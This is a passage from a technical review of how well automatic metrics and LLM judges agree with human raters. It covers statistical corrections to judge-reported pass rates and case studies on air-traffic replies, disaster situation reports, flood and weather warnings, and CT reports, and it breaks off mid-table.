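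Averaging scores by system can't help if the systems are about equally good. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) found that ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgments drops to nearly zero among systems with very similar scores. When there are few systems, agreement can even look stronger for single items than for whole systems. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), all the correlations between metrics and human judgments were statistically significant for single sentences, but only one was for whole systems.

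A correlation measured over few systems is very uncertain. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.97 over 16 systems, and about 0.09 to 0.99 over five. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) therefore calls for confidence intervals on every reported correlation. Scoring more messages per system also helps, and people don't have to read them all. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024), the system-level correlation rose as the metric scored more summaries from each system.

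Item-level results need intervals too. For the 100 flood warnings, a common approximation gives an interval for kappa of −0.02 to 0.69. The 40% detection rate is based on ten faulty warnings, so the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 69%.

### When readers disagree

People's marks contain errors and differences of opinion, so even a perfect score would not correlate perfectly with them. The reliability of a panel, R, is the correlation one would expect between its average marks and those of a second, similar panel. The highest correlation that a score can be expected to reach with the panel is √R, which is one way to define the human ceiling. If the reliability of one rater is R₁, that of k raters is:

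Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, calculates these figures for SummEval. For coherence, R₁ is 0.56 for a single expert, so three experts together have a reliability of 0.79, which gives a ceiling of 0.89. The largest judge model reached a correlation of 0.57. One expert's correlation with the other two was 0.72, which is a simpler benchmark for a judge.

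These ceilings may be too high, because the experts rated the summaries twice and could see each other's first marks the second time. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for any number of raters. Some experts may have corrected mistakes, and others may have conformed to their colleagues' marks. Raters who see a machine's score before marking could be influenced in the same way, and the measured agreement would then partly reflect copying. Having raters record their marks before they see the score would avoid this.

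A panel's ratings can be reliable and still be the wrong standard. Five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries as the experts, and their averages were just as reliable. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The experts' marks predicted the crowdworkers' marks no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers' marks varied with the source article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. Narayanan concludes that an agreement figure means little unless the raters are identified. Emergency managers and residents might also rate a flood warning differently.

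Disagreement among people can also make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues used a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another. Over all items, the people's agreement with each other was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, and a judge's agreement with their majority was 0.72, so the judge looked as good as a person. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the judge gave a different answer 11% of the time. The gap between people and judge on those items is partly due to selection, since the people's agreement there is perfect by definition, but the judge still made these errors on questions that no person found doubtful. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for clear and disputed items.

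### Can a judge replace a human rater?

A correlation or kappa doesn't say how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too.
2. The tester sets one person aside. For each item, the tester measures how well the judge matches the remaining people, and how well the excluded person matches them. For labels, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
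3. The tester calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the excluded person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
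5. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 for each person and corrects for running several tests at once.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

When errors are rare, a judge can pass the standard version while missing all of them. Suppose three duty officers agree on all 100 warnings, ten of which are faulty, and a judge passes every warning. Whichever officer the tester sets aside, the judge does at least as well as that officer on 90 warnings, and the officer does at least as well as the judge on all 100. The gap of 0.10 is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.2 (t = −3.3), so the judge wins against every officer without catching a single fault. With an allowance of 0.1, it would fail. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which a test of warnings would need.

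The test also requires the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet the requirements of the existing tests. Their version repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each item and replaces one with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the judge. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If alpha is 0.70 among people, it must stay above 0.67 with the judge included, allowing for sampling error. The judge that passes everything would fail because the officers agreed perfectly, which leaves no margin for added disagreement. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

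Both tests measure whether a judge behaves like the people on the panel. If all three officers overlook Mill Lane, a judge that also overlooks it will do well on both.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

A judge's errors usually bias the pass rate that a team reports. Suppose 70% of a system's messages are good, and a judge passes 95% of good messages and rejects 60% of bad ones. Then 0.95 × 70% = 66.5% of all messages pass correctly and 0.40 × 30% = 12% pass wrongly, so the reported pass rate is 78.5%. With these error rates, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below about 89% and too low when it is above that.

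Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse the calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With p for the reported pass rate:

True pass rate = (p + b − 1) / (g + b − 1) = (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.70

The team has to estimate g and b from messages that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. With θ for the corrected rate, n for the number of messages that only the judge has scored, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of good and bad labelled messages:

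Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × g(1 − g)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀] / (g + b − 1)²

The denominator is J squared, so a weak judge makes the result very uncertain.

Newer methods use the human labels differently. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's average error on the labelled messages and subtracts it:

PPI estimate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled messages − (judge's pass rate on labelled messages − people's pass rate on labelled messages)

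A refinement, PPI++, starts from the people's pass rate and uses the judge only for an adjustment, with a weight λ that is smaller for a less accurate judge:

PPI++ estimate = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled messages − judge's pass rate on labelled messages)

Suppose people label 200 messages, 140 good and 60 bad, and the judge also scores 1,000 others. The published formulas give these 95% margins:

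| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 78.5% | ±2.5 points |
| People's 200 labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 70% | ±9.4 points |
| PPI | 70% | ±5.9 points |
| PPI++ | 70% | ±5.3 points |

The raw rate has the smallest margin of error, but it is wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction is right on average, but here it is less precise than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

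Even PPI++ gains little in this example. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the gain as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same margin of error without a judge. Here, 200 labels and 1,000 judge scores give an effective sample size of about 290. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with people is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. The judge in this example falls between these thresholds, at 0.38.

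Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased when the proportion of bad messages differs between the labelled sample and the rest, while the alternatives can become biased. This matters for a team that adds faulty warnings to its sample to measure missed errors.

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions, where one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In that test, reusing one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Each system therefore needs its own labelled messages until a team has shown that the judge's error rates are the same across systems.

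High agreement doesn't remove the need for a correction. Arawjo simulated researchers who run significance tests directly on a judge's scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge's scores contain little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks significant. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels.

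### How often researchers check

*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) reviews 110 papers from two 2023 conferences, of which 102 evaluated a system that generates text. Although 53 papers used both automatic metrics and human evaluation, only a small minority of papers related the two, with or without statistics. The papers used metrics 634 times and gave no reason in 77% of cases. They justified a metric by its correlation with human judgement in only five cases.

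The larger survey by Yang and colleagues, published in January 2026, looked specifically at LLM judges. Of 679 papers that used one, 254 (37.4%) compared its judgements with people's. In 2025, when nearly half of all papers used a judge, only 16% reported such a comparison. A language model extracted these figures from the papers and agreed with human readers on 89% of a sample of 90.

One survey covers all automatic metrics and the other only judges, so together they don't show a trend. Some papers may also rely on earlier validations without citing them. But cost doesn't fully explain the missing comparisons, because another 179 papers in the survey by Yang and colleagues used both a judge and human raters and never compared them. In 76% of these papers, the judge and the raters had scored at least one of the same qualities.

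## How well do the scores agree with human readers?

Seven recent studies compared automatic scores with people's judgements of controller transmissions, situation reports, weather guidance, public warnings, medical reports and lists of facts. The scores agreed closely with people when a program checked one small fact at a time against a known answer, but much less when a single score covered a whole message.

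### Similarity scores on controller transmissions

In the study by Ghazanfari and colleagues, nine models generated 19,440 replies under 180 combinations of model, prompt and context. For each combination, GPT-5.5 scored the 25 replies most similar to the real controller's, 4,500 in all, from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. A human expert then scored 180 of these replies, 20 from each model, on the same criteria.

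The researchers also calculated several similarity scores between each reply and the real one, including these four:

- BLEU-1 measures how many of the reply's words also occur in the real one.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps.
- TF-IDF similarity gives extra weight to rarer words, such as frequencies and callsigns.
- Embedding similarity compares the meaning of the two texts as a whole.

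ROUGE-L depends heavily on word order. The false flood warning still has an F1 of 0.87, because the words it shares with the reference are in the same order. The correct warning that begins "Get out of Lower Town and Mill Lane" shares only eight words with the reference in the same order, because it names the areas before the river level. Its F1 is 2 × 8 / (24 + 28) = 0.31, half its score when word order was ignored.

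The table shows the rank correlation of each score with the judge's and the expert's overall marks:

| Score | Single replies, with the judge | Single replies, with the expert | Nine models, with the judge | Nine models, with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| TF-IDF | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
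| LLM judge | – | 0.67 | – | 0.86 |

ROUGE-L ranks the models in almost the same order as the judge does, and Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend it for choosing between models. But with only nine models, the correlation of 0.81 with the expert has a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.96. The three commercial models also beat all six open ones on both ROUGE-L and the judge's marks. That gap would give a rank correlation of about 0.68 even if the order within each group were random. ROUGE-L may therefore be less reliable for choosing between two similar models.

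ROUGE-L is a weak guide to the quality of a single reply, because a controller can often give several correct answers. Embedding similarity is almost useless, because all controller transmissions have similar meanings. BLEU-1 rose only for replies that the judge gave the top mark.

The judge marked only the quarter of replies most similar to the real ones, which narrows the range of ROUGE-L and probably lowers its correlation. However, the judge also saw the real reply as an example of a correct answer and may have rewarded resemblance to it, which would raise the correlation. On the same 180 replies, ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.53 with the judge but 0.34 with the expert, and the lower figure is the better estimate of agreement with people.

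A similarity score can also rise when correctness doesn't improve. When the prompt included a full transcript of a different flight, ROUGE-L improved for eight of the nine models, but the judge's overall mark rose by only 0.04 points, a change indistinguishable from chance. The transcript seems to have helped the models imitate a controller's phrasing, but it couldn't provide the content of a message for a given moment of another flight.

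### The judge against the expert

The judge and the expert agreed fairly well on the overall mark, with a weighted kappa of 0.60. Their agreement on the separate criteria varied:

| Criterion | Judge's average | Expert's average | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phraseology | 3.24 | 4.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Operational correctness | 2.89 | 3.79 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Callsign | 4.43 | 4.86 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
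| Conciseness | 4.34 | 4.51 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Safety | 3.63 | 3.91 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| No invented facts | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Overall | 3.12 | 3.91 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The human readers and the judge both gave high marks for callsigns and conciseness and their lowest marks for correctness, so the models' weakness in content is not just a result of how the judge scores. Over all 4,500 replies, the judge's averages were about 4.1 for callsigns and for conciseness, and 2.1 for correctness.

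The expert marked replies higher than the judge did, and the gap grew as the judge's marks fell, from 0.40 points for replies the judge marked 4 or 5 to 0.91 for those around 3 and 1.44 for those marked 1 or 2. Ghazanfari and colleagues think it is safer for a tool that screens messages to be too strict than too lenient. Part of the growth in the gap is a selection effect, though, because replies with very low marks include some that the judge marked too low, and any second rater would tend to mark those higher.

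Some of the expert's leniency also looks like a mistake. In one case, the pilot was looking for a helicopter that the controller had reported. The real controller then said it was no longer a concern and let the pilot descend. Gemma 2 9B instead announced traffic inbound to a runway, which nobody had mentioned. The judge gave this reply 1 overall, but the expert gave it 5 on every criterion, including the one for not inventing facts.

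The expert's marks were not independent of the judge's, because the file the expert filled in showed the judge's marks next to the empty fields. This probably raised the agreement. The study also used only one expert, so it can't compare the judge's agreement with the expert to the agreement between two experts. The 180 replies were better than average, because the researchers chose half of them from those that the judge had marked 4 or 5. The judge's average was 3.12 on this sample but about 2.3 on all 4,500 replies. The expert was most lenient with the worst replies, so the gap between the expert's and the judge's marks is probably wider than 0.79 points across the full set.

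### Completeness of situation reports

Kumar scores situation reports on the 15 kinds of information that professional reports usually contain. An LLM judge decides whether a report covers each kind fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and the average is the report's completeness. For five disasters, Kumar scored 121 professional reports and 261 that two DeepSeek models had written from social media posts. Half of the prompts listed the 15 kinds as section headings, and the rest were generic.

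Professional reports don't score 1 on this measure, because few of them cover everything. For Cyclone Idai, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the professional reports averaged 0.821, which is the human ceiling, and the best group of generated reports averaged 0.827. The difference has a 95% interval of −0.049 to 0.059, so it could easily be chance. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, the professional reports scored higher, at 0.845 to 0.819, and they also scored higher with the two other judges.

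The judges also read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, so they saw only part of 30 of the 56 professional reports on Idai. When Gemini read 12 long professional reports from three disasters in full, their completeness scores rose by 0.056 on average. That is about nine times the difference between the two groups' scores, so the professional reports on Idai were probably more complete than the generated ones.

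A model that receives 15 headings could earn points by printing them with nothing underneath. Kumar therefore added a rule in code that counts a heading with an empty section as absent, and a section of fewer than eight words as partly covered at most. The rule lowered the best group's score only from 0.827 to 0.824, so the sections did contain text.

But completeness doesn't measure whether the text is correct or leaves things out. The same reports reproduced few of the official figures for the day. Even for deaths, injuries and missing people, they gave between 12.5% and 52.1% of the official numbers, depending on the disaster. They were also less likely than professional reports to state their own date, issuing organisation and series number. That gap appeared with every judge and for all five disasters. Relief workers need to know whether a figure is from today and who issued it.

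Kumar checked the judges on 100 items from the Idai reports. Each item was one report and one kind of information, and half of them came from generated reports. Kumar labelled them without seeing the judges' verdicts:

| Judge | Same label as Kumar | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.8% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 85.6% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.0% | 0.80 |

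Kumar's plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but did not name the statistic. All four judges pass if the statistic is the share of identical labels, but only Gemini passes if it is kappa.

The judges also agreed with Kumar less on generated reports than on professional ones. Gemini's kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.73, and Luna's from 0.76 to 0.47. The figures for generated reports are the ones that matter here, since those are what an automatic scorer will score. Even these may be too high, because Kumar had approved the definitions of the 15 kinds, and an independent relief worker might read them differently.

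### Do common scores track completeness?

Kumar next tested whether three common scores rise with completeness, using the generated reports on Idai and on Hurricanes Irma and Maria. Two of the scores, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, compare each generated report with professional ones. For the third, a generic judge that was not given the list of 15 kinds of information rated each report's usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility from 1 to 10.

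ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the generic judge all failed to measure completeness. ROUGE-L had no significant correlation with completeness for any of the disasters, and the sign of the correlation varied between them. The generic judge's correlation was 0.25 for Idai and negative for the two hurricanes, and none of these results was significant after correcting for nine tests. BERTScore's correlation was between −0.43 and −0.47 for all three disasters, so more complete reports tended to get lower scores.

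Length partly explains the negative correlation between BERTScore and completeness. Longer reports on Idai were more complete (a correlation of 0.53) and had lower BERTScores (a correlation of −0.45). After adjusting for length, the correlation between BERTScore and completeness is still −0.25.

In this comparison, LLM judges rather than people scored completeness. The judge for the two hurricanes was Luna, which had matched Kumar's labels on generated reports only moderately well. Random errors by the judge would push every correlation towards zero, so they could hide a real link between completeness and ROUGE-L, but they could not produce a consistently negative correlation for BERTScore.

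This finding matters for LT4CPR, an open competition in writing situation reports automatically, which ranks entries by the average of BERTScore and BLEURT, a trained similarity score. Because half of that average is BERTScore, the ranking may not favour the reports that cover the most, although Kumar did not test BLEURT or the competition's own reference reports.

### Matching numbers and phrases

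Simple text matching is cheap, and two of the studies checked it by hand. Kumar's program extracted the numbers from each report and looked for exactly the same numbers in that day's posts. Kumar then checked samples of the results:

| Result of the program | Checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A number from a generated report occurs in the posts | 25 | 24 |
| An official number occurs in the posts | 25 | 4 |
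| An official number does not occur in the posts | 50 | 45 |

The program was reliable for generated reports because the models had taken their numbers from the posts. For official figures, most matches were coincidences, because a common number such as 10 is likely to appear somewhere in hundreds of posts with another meaning.

The errors partly cancel out in the total. For Idai, the program found 14.3% of the official figures in the posts. If the sample error rates apply there, the true share is 0.143 × 4/25 + 0.857 × 5/50 = 0.11, or 11%. The total is therefore roughly right, although most of the individual matches are wrong. A warning system that checks one number in one message needs that match to be right.

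Fadurudeen tried to detect false reassurance, where the weather assistant tells people that no alert or hazard exists although an official alert is in force, with a regular expression (a text pattern that a program searches for). Against an initial set of 108 hand-labelled answers, the pattern had a precision of 28.6% and a recall of 24.0%. Fadurudeen then refined the definition and labelled all 342 answers to the alert cases. Against these final labels, only 4 of the 21 answers that the pattern flagged were false reassurance, and it missed 53 of the 57 real cases.

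The main reason is probably that all the false reassurance was indirect. A pattern that matches "no active alerts" misses "The river looks quiet this evening", which would be just as misleading at Harlow Bridge.

The pattern's errors also led to a wrong conclusion about how to fix the problem. Fadurudeen had tested whether an assistant without access to alerts does better if the prompt tells it to admit this:

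| Assistant | False reassurance according to the pattern | According to hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| With access to alerts | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Without access | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| Without access, told to say so | 5.8% | 44.9% |

By the pattern's count, the instruction removed most of the false reassurance, but the hand labels showed a small increase, which could be chance. The instruction did change the wording, since 12 of the 69 answers now disclosed the missing data. The pattern's count evidently fell because of some change in wording, while the misleading content remained.

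The hand labels also depended on how false reassurance was defined. In the first round, Fadurudeen marked 25 of the 108 answers as false reassurance. After the definition changed, 22 of these no longer counted, and four others did. Agreement between the two rounds was low (kappa about 0.10), although the same person labelled the same answers. Many of the answers that dropped out named the real alert but played it down, which a duty officer might still consider dangerous. Fadurudeen also built the assistant, and there was no second rater. The pattern failed under both definitions, so that conclusion holds, but the exact rates are less certain.

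### Choosing the better of two warnings

*CrisiText* tested Llama 3.3 70B as a judge of emergency warnings by comparing its choices with those of crowdworkers. For each good warning, GPT-4o-mini had also written versions with a poor tone, poor instructions to the public, or both. The crowdworkers and the model each saw a good warning next to a worse one and chose the better, either for tone or for instructions. The model agreed with the crowdworkers 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65.

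Neither the people nor the judge model fully separated the two qualities. When only the tone was poor, both warnings were supposed to contain sound instructions, so choices about the instructions should have split roughly evenly. Instead, people preferred the good warning's instructions 80% of the time, and the judge model did so 74% of the time. The poor tone may have made the instructions look worse, or GPT-4o-mini may have damaged them while changing the tone.

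These pairs were also easy to judge, because the bad versions were bad on purpose. The researchers later used the same judge to compare warnings from models trained in two different ways. It chose each about half the time, while one method had clearly better word-overlap scores. People didn't compare these warnings, so the earlier kappa doesn't show whether the judge or the overlap scores were right.

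Two experts in crisis communication also read 1,000 of the good warnings. They found wrong advice in five and made small edits to 38. Wrong advice is the error that matters most in practice, but a test with deliberately worsened warnings doesn't show whether a judge would have caught these five. The researchers write that they did little analysis of factual accuracy.

### Scores built from small questions

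Three studies broke a text into small items before scoring it. *CT-FineBench* (Yuan, Chang and colleagues, 2026) scores reports that models write from CT scans. As with warnings, one wrong size or location in such a report can change what the reader does. The benchmark uses the question-and-answer method and takes its questions, such as one about the diameter of a lung nodule, from the radiologist's report. A chest report yields about 15 questions and an abdominal report about four. Each answer from the generated report earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points depending on how well it matches the radiologist's. A missing answer earns 0, and the score is the average.

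Two experts rated the factual accuracy of 100 generated chest reports and 100 generated abdominal reports on a ten-point scale. Yuan and colleagues compared the experts' average ratings with seven scores. They also made two altered versions of the radiologists' reports, one paraphrased with the same facts and one with small factual errors. A good score should be high for the paraphrased version and clearly lower for the one with errors.

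| Score | Correlation with experts, chest | Correlation with experts, abdominal | Paraphrased chest reports | Chest reports with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 28.0 | 70.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.17 | 0.12 | 34.3 | 75.3 |
| BERTScore | 0.35 | 0.31 | 89.5 | 95.0 |
| RadGraph | 0.16 | 0.37 | 22.2 | 42.9 |
| RaTEScore | 0.52 | 0.33 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| GREEN | 0.11 | 0.31 | 56.1 | 19.2 |
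| CT-FineBench | 0.62 | 0.33 | 74.5 | 39.1 |

RadGraph and RaTEScore compare medical terms, and GREEN is a language model trained to find errors in medical reports.

The new score agreed best with the experts on chest reports, but its lead is uncertain. With 100 reports, its correlation of 0.62 has a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.73, which includes RaTEScore's 0.52. On abdominal reports, the new score had the highest rank correlation (0.40), but RadGraph had a higher linear correlation. Four questions may be too few to measure an abdominal report well. The study does not report how closely the two experts agreed with each other, so we can't compare the scores' agreement with the experts to the agreement between experts.

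GREEN's results show that a test with planted errors cannot replace a comparison with people. GREEN separated the paraphrased chest reports from the faulty ones very clearly, but its correlation with the experts on chest reports was the lowest of all seven. Real generated reports differ from those written by the radiologists in many more ways than a single changed size or location.

The new score also has two gaps that would matter for a warning. Its questions come only from the reference, so it doesn't penalise an invented finding unrelated to them. It gives full marks to any number within 10% of the right one, so it would accept the false flood peak.

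The closest agreement with people comes from *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), which asked models 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 facts, such as the nominees for an award in a given year. A program splits each answer into items, pairs each one with the most similar item in the reference, and asks an LLM judge whether each pair matches, which gives an F1 score. People graded 3,313 items from 571 answers, and the program's F1 scores had a correlation of 0.965 with theirs. The pairing was right for 99.7% of the items.

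A judge with four billion parameters ranked the answers almost exactly as the default judge with 120 billion did (rank correlation 0.97). Splitting the list mattered much more than the judge's size. When a judge marked the whole list at once, its marks agreed poorly with human marks, because it tended to accept a list in which most items looked plausible. A judge that marks a warning this way could easily accept a list of areas that leaves out Mill Lane.

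The correlation is high partly because most of the items are names and dates with one right answer, which is very different from the open choice a controller faces. The answers also varied widely in quality, since even the best model scored below 37% in ordinary use, and such variation raises any correlation.

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that answer questions about long PDF files. A system has to name the pages it used, mark the relevant regions on them and state the facts it found there. An LLM judge decides whether the answer supports each fact that people recorded. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each reached a kappa of 0.77 to 0.79 against the human labels when used as the judge.

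The annotators agreed with one another less than this, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which is possible because a combined label is more reliable than one person's. Their disagreement also means that a difference of 0.02 between two judges is too small to guide a choice between them.

Feng and colleagues had people label 190 marked regions as covered, imprecisely covered or not covered, then measured how well four judges and three formulas for overlapping areas matched these labels. GPT-5.4 did worse than the formulas, Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus did slightly better, by 0.05 to 0.08 on a rank correlation. The area in an emergency alert is also a region, on a map instead of a page, so a formula that measures how much of the threatened district the alert covers is a strong baseline for a judge.

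### The evidence for each property

Most of these studies concern information accuracy. Their results support checking facts one by one, with a reference that contains the right value. They also show that you can't tell from a high correlation how many errors a score misses, which is what an emergency manager most needs to know. Two of the studies give some idea of this. Gemini recognised seven of the nine items in Kumar's sample where the information was absent, and Fadurudeen's pattern found four of 57 false reassurances. Both numbers come from a single rater.

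There is much less evidence on format. Researchers seldom compare format checks with people's judgments, probably because a schema already defines the correct form. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, for example, use a fixed pattern to test whether an answer is the right type of list with at least three items, but they compare only the F1 with people's judgments.

Phraseology takes some judgement to score, and the judge and the controller expert agreed least on it, with a kappa of 0.36. One reply suggests that the judge let errors in content lower its phraseology score. A pilot in the air asked to land, and the model answered, "Cessna 715 Mike Tango, taxi to the run-up via zulu." The expert gave it 5 for phraseology and 1 for correctness, since the wording is standard but the instruction makes no sense for an aircraft in flight. The judge gave it 1 for both. A judge shown only the transmission, without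 the conversation, could not mark down the phraseology for this error.

Human readers could also help test format rules that check for one thing as a proxy for another. For example, the checker for plain-text flood warnings does not distinguish a deadline from a time of issue, so readers could count how many of the messages it accepts contain no deadline.

None of the seven studies scores logical coherence separately. The closest case is the taxi instruction, which conflicts with everything the pilot had said before. Such conflicts lower the mark for operational correctness. Apart from the overall mark, this is the criterion on which the judge and the expert ranked replies most alike (a correlation of 0.63), but it also covers wrong frequencies and altitudes, so the figure doesn't isolate coherence. Narayanan's analysis compared judges' marks with experts' marks for the coherence of news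 summaries. But those marks mostly reflect how well the sentences fit together, and a summary that fits together well can still contain a logical error, such as telling people to leave an hour after the river peaks.

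## Do the three scores agree with one another, and how should they be combined?

Two programs that measure the information accuracy of the same flood warnings should produce scores that rise and fall together, which researchers call convergent validity. Scores for format and information accuracy should be able to differ, because a perfectly formatted message can contain false facts. Researchers call this discriminant validity.

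### A table of properties and methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised a table for testing both kinds of validity at once. A researcher measures several properties by several methods and enters the correlation between every pair of scores. The table below uses invented numbers for the three properties, each scored by code and by an LLM judge. The code scores are the share of format checks passed, the F1 of the fields, and the share of cross-field rules that hold.

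| | Code: format | Code: information | Code: coherence | Judge: format | Judge: information | Judge: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: format | 1.00 | | | | | |
| Code: information | 0.10 | 1.00 | | | | |
| Code: coherence | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.00 | | | |
| Judge: format | **0.60** | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 | | |
| Judge: information | 0.15 | **0.65** | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.90 | |
| Judge: coherence | 0.10 | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

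The diagonal shows how well each score agrees with itself when the scorer runs twice. The bold values compare two methods of measuring the same property. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which tests ways of assessing physical strain at work, lists rules for reading such a table, including these:

- The diagonal should hold the highest values.
- A bold value should be higher than the others in its row that also compare code with the judge.
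- A bold value should be higher than any correlation between two different properties measured by the same method.

The invented table breaks only the last rule. The judge's three marks correlate with each other at 0.70 to 0.75, but with the matching code scores at only 0.50 to 0.65. The three marks for each warning probably all reflect one general impression.

Some researchers also set a minimum margin. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which gave models two personality questionnaires, requires each bold value to exceed the others in its row and column by more than 0.40 on average. In the invented table, the margin is 0.48 for format, 0.39 for information and 0.26 for coherence. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes the same kind of table for tests of language models' abilities.

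If constrained decoding makes every message valid, the format score is the same for all of them, and its correlation with the other scores is undefined. Gating can also distort the correlations. If a scorer gives every invalid message zero for information, the format and information scores correlate even when the content of invalid messages is as good as that of valid ones. The correlations should therefore be calculated from the scores before any gating.

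### Two measures of the same facts

AI agents often pass work to one another in messages, and some of the content may get lost each time. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) measured this loss in two ways. Each test began with a brief containing twelve facts, such as a ticket's owner, a deadline and a port number. An agent rewrote the brief for the next agent, which saw only that message and rewrote it in turn, until there were six messages. The agents used one of five formats, including free prose, JSON and key-value lines.

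String recall is the share of facts whose original wording appears in the message. For question-answering recall, a strong model reads the message and answers one question about each fact, and a program compares its answers with the original facts.

When the agent was a strong model, question-answering recall stayed at 97.3% or higher in every format. String recall was 8.3 points lower for the key-value format and 4.0 points lower for triples, which state each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object. Both formats reword facts without changing them. For example, `leave_by: 19:00` keeps the deadline but doesn't contain the phrase "should leave by 19:00".

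With a weak model of 1.5 billion parameters, the gap reversed for three of the five formats, with question-answering recall 3 to 5 points below string recall. Zeng attributes this to damaged messages that keep the words but mix up how they relate. For example, a warning that swaps the deadlines of two districts would still get full marks for string recall. String recall therefore scores good messages too low and bad ones too high.

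The two measures still agreed on the main result, that the format matters more when the agent is weak. The spread between formats was 8.7 times as wide with the weak model as with the strong one by question-answering recall, but only 2.2 times as wide by string recall. String recall gave the strong model lower scores for harmless rewording, which made the formats look further apart with that model than they were.

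Zeng's results also show that well-formatted messages can lose information. Similarly, records can satisfy a schema but contain wrong values, and models can sound like controllers but give the wrong instruction. Only 1% of the weak model's JSON messages were invalid, but after six messages its JSON kept only about 75% of the facts. Zeng scored invalid messages as they stood, so a penalty for bad syntax does not explain the loss.

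Two scores for information accuracy can also disagree because they check a message against different sources. In another test, Zeng replaced the owner's name with a wrong one after the third message. The wrong name remained in 83–100% of the final messages, depending on the format. Such a message is accurate when checked against the previous message but has an error when checked against the original brief. The tests used invented briefs and only two main models, and the strong model also did the grading, so the exact gaps may differ elsewhere.

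### Similarity scores and a judge on long answers

Measures can agree better on long texts if the texts follow a fixed pattern. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had 12 systems solve exam cases in German law. GPT-5.4 mini marked each answer out of 100, and several automatic metrics compared it with an expert's solution. The table shows how closely the metrics followed the judge on a set of 15 cases:

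| Metric | Compares | Single answers (Pearson) | Twelve systems (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
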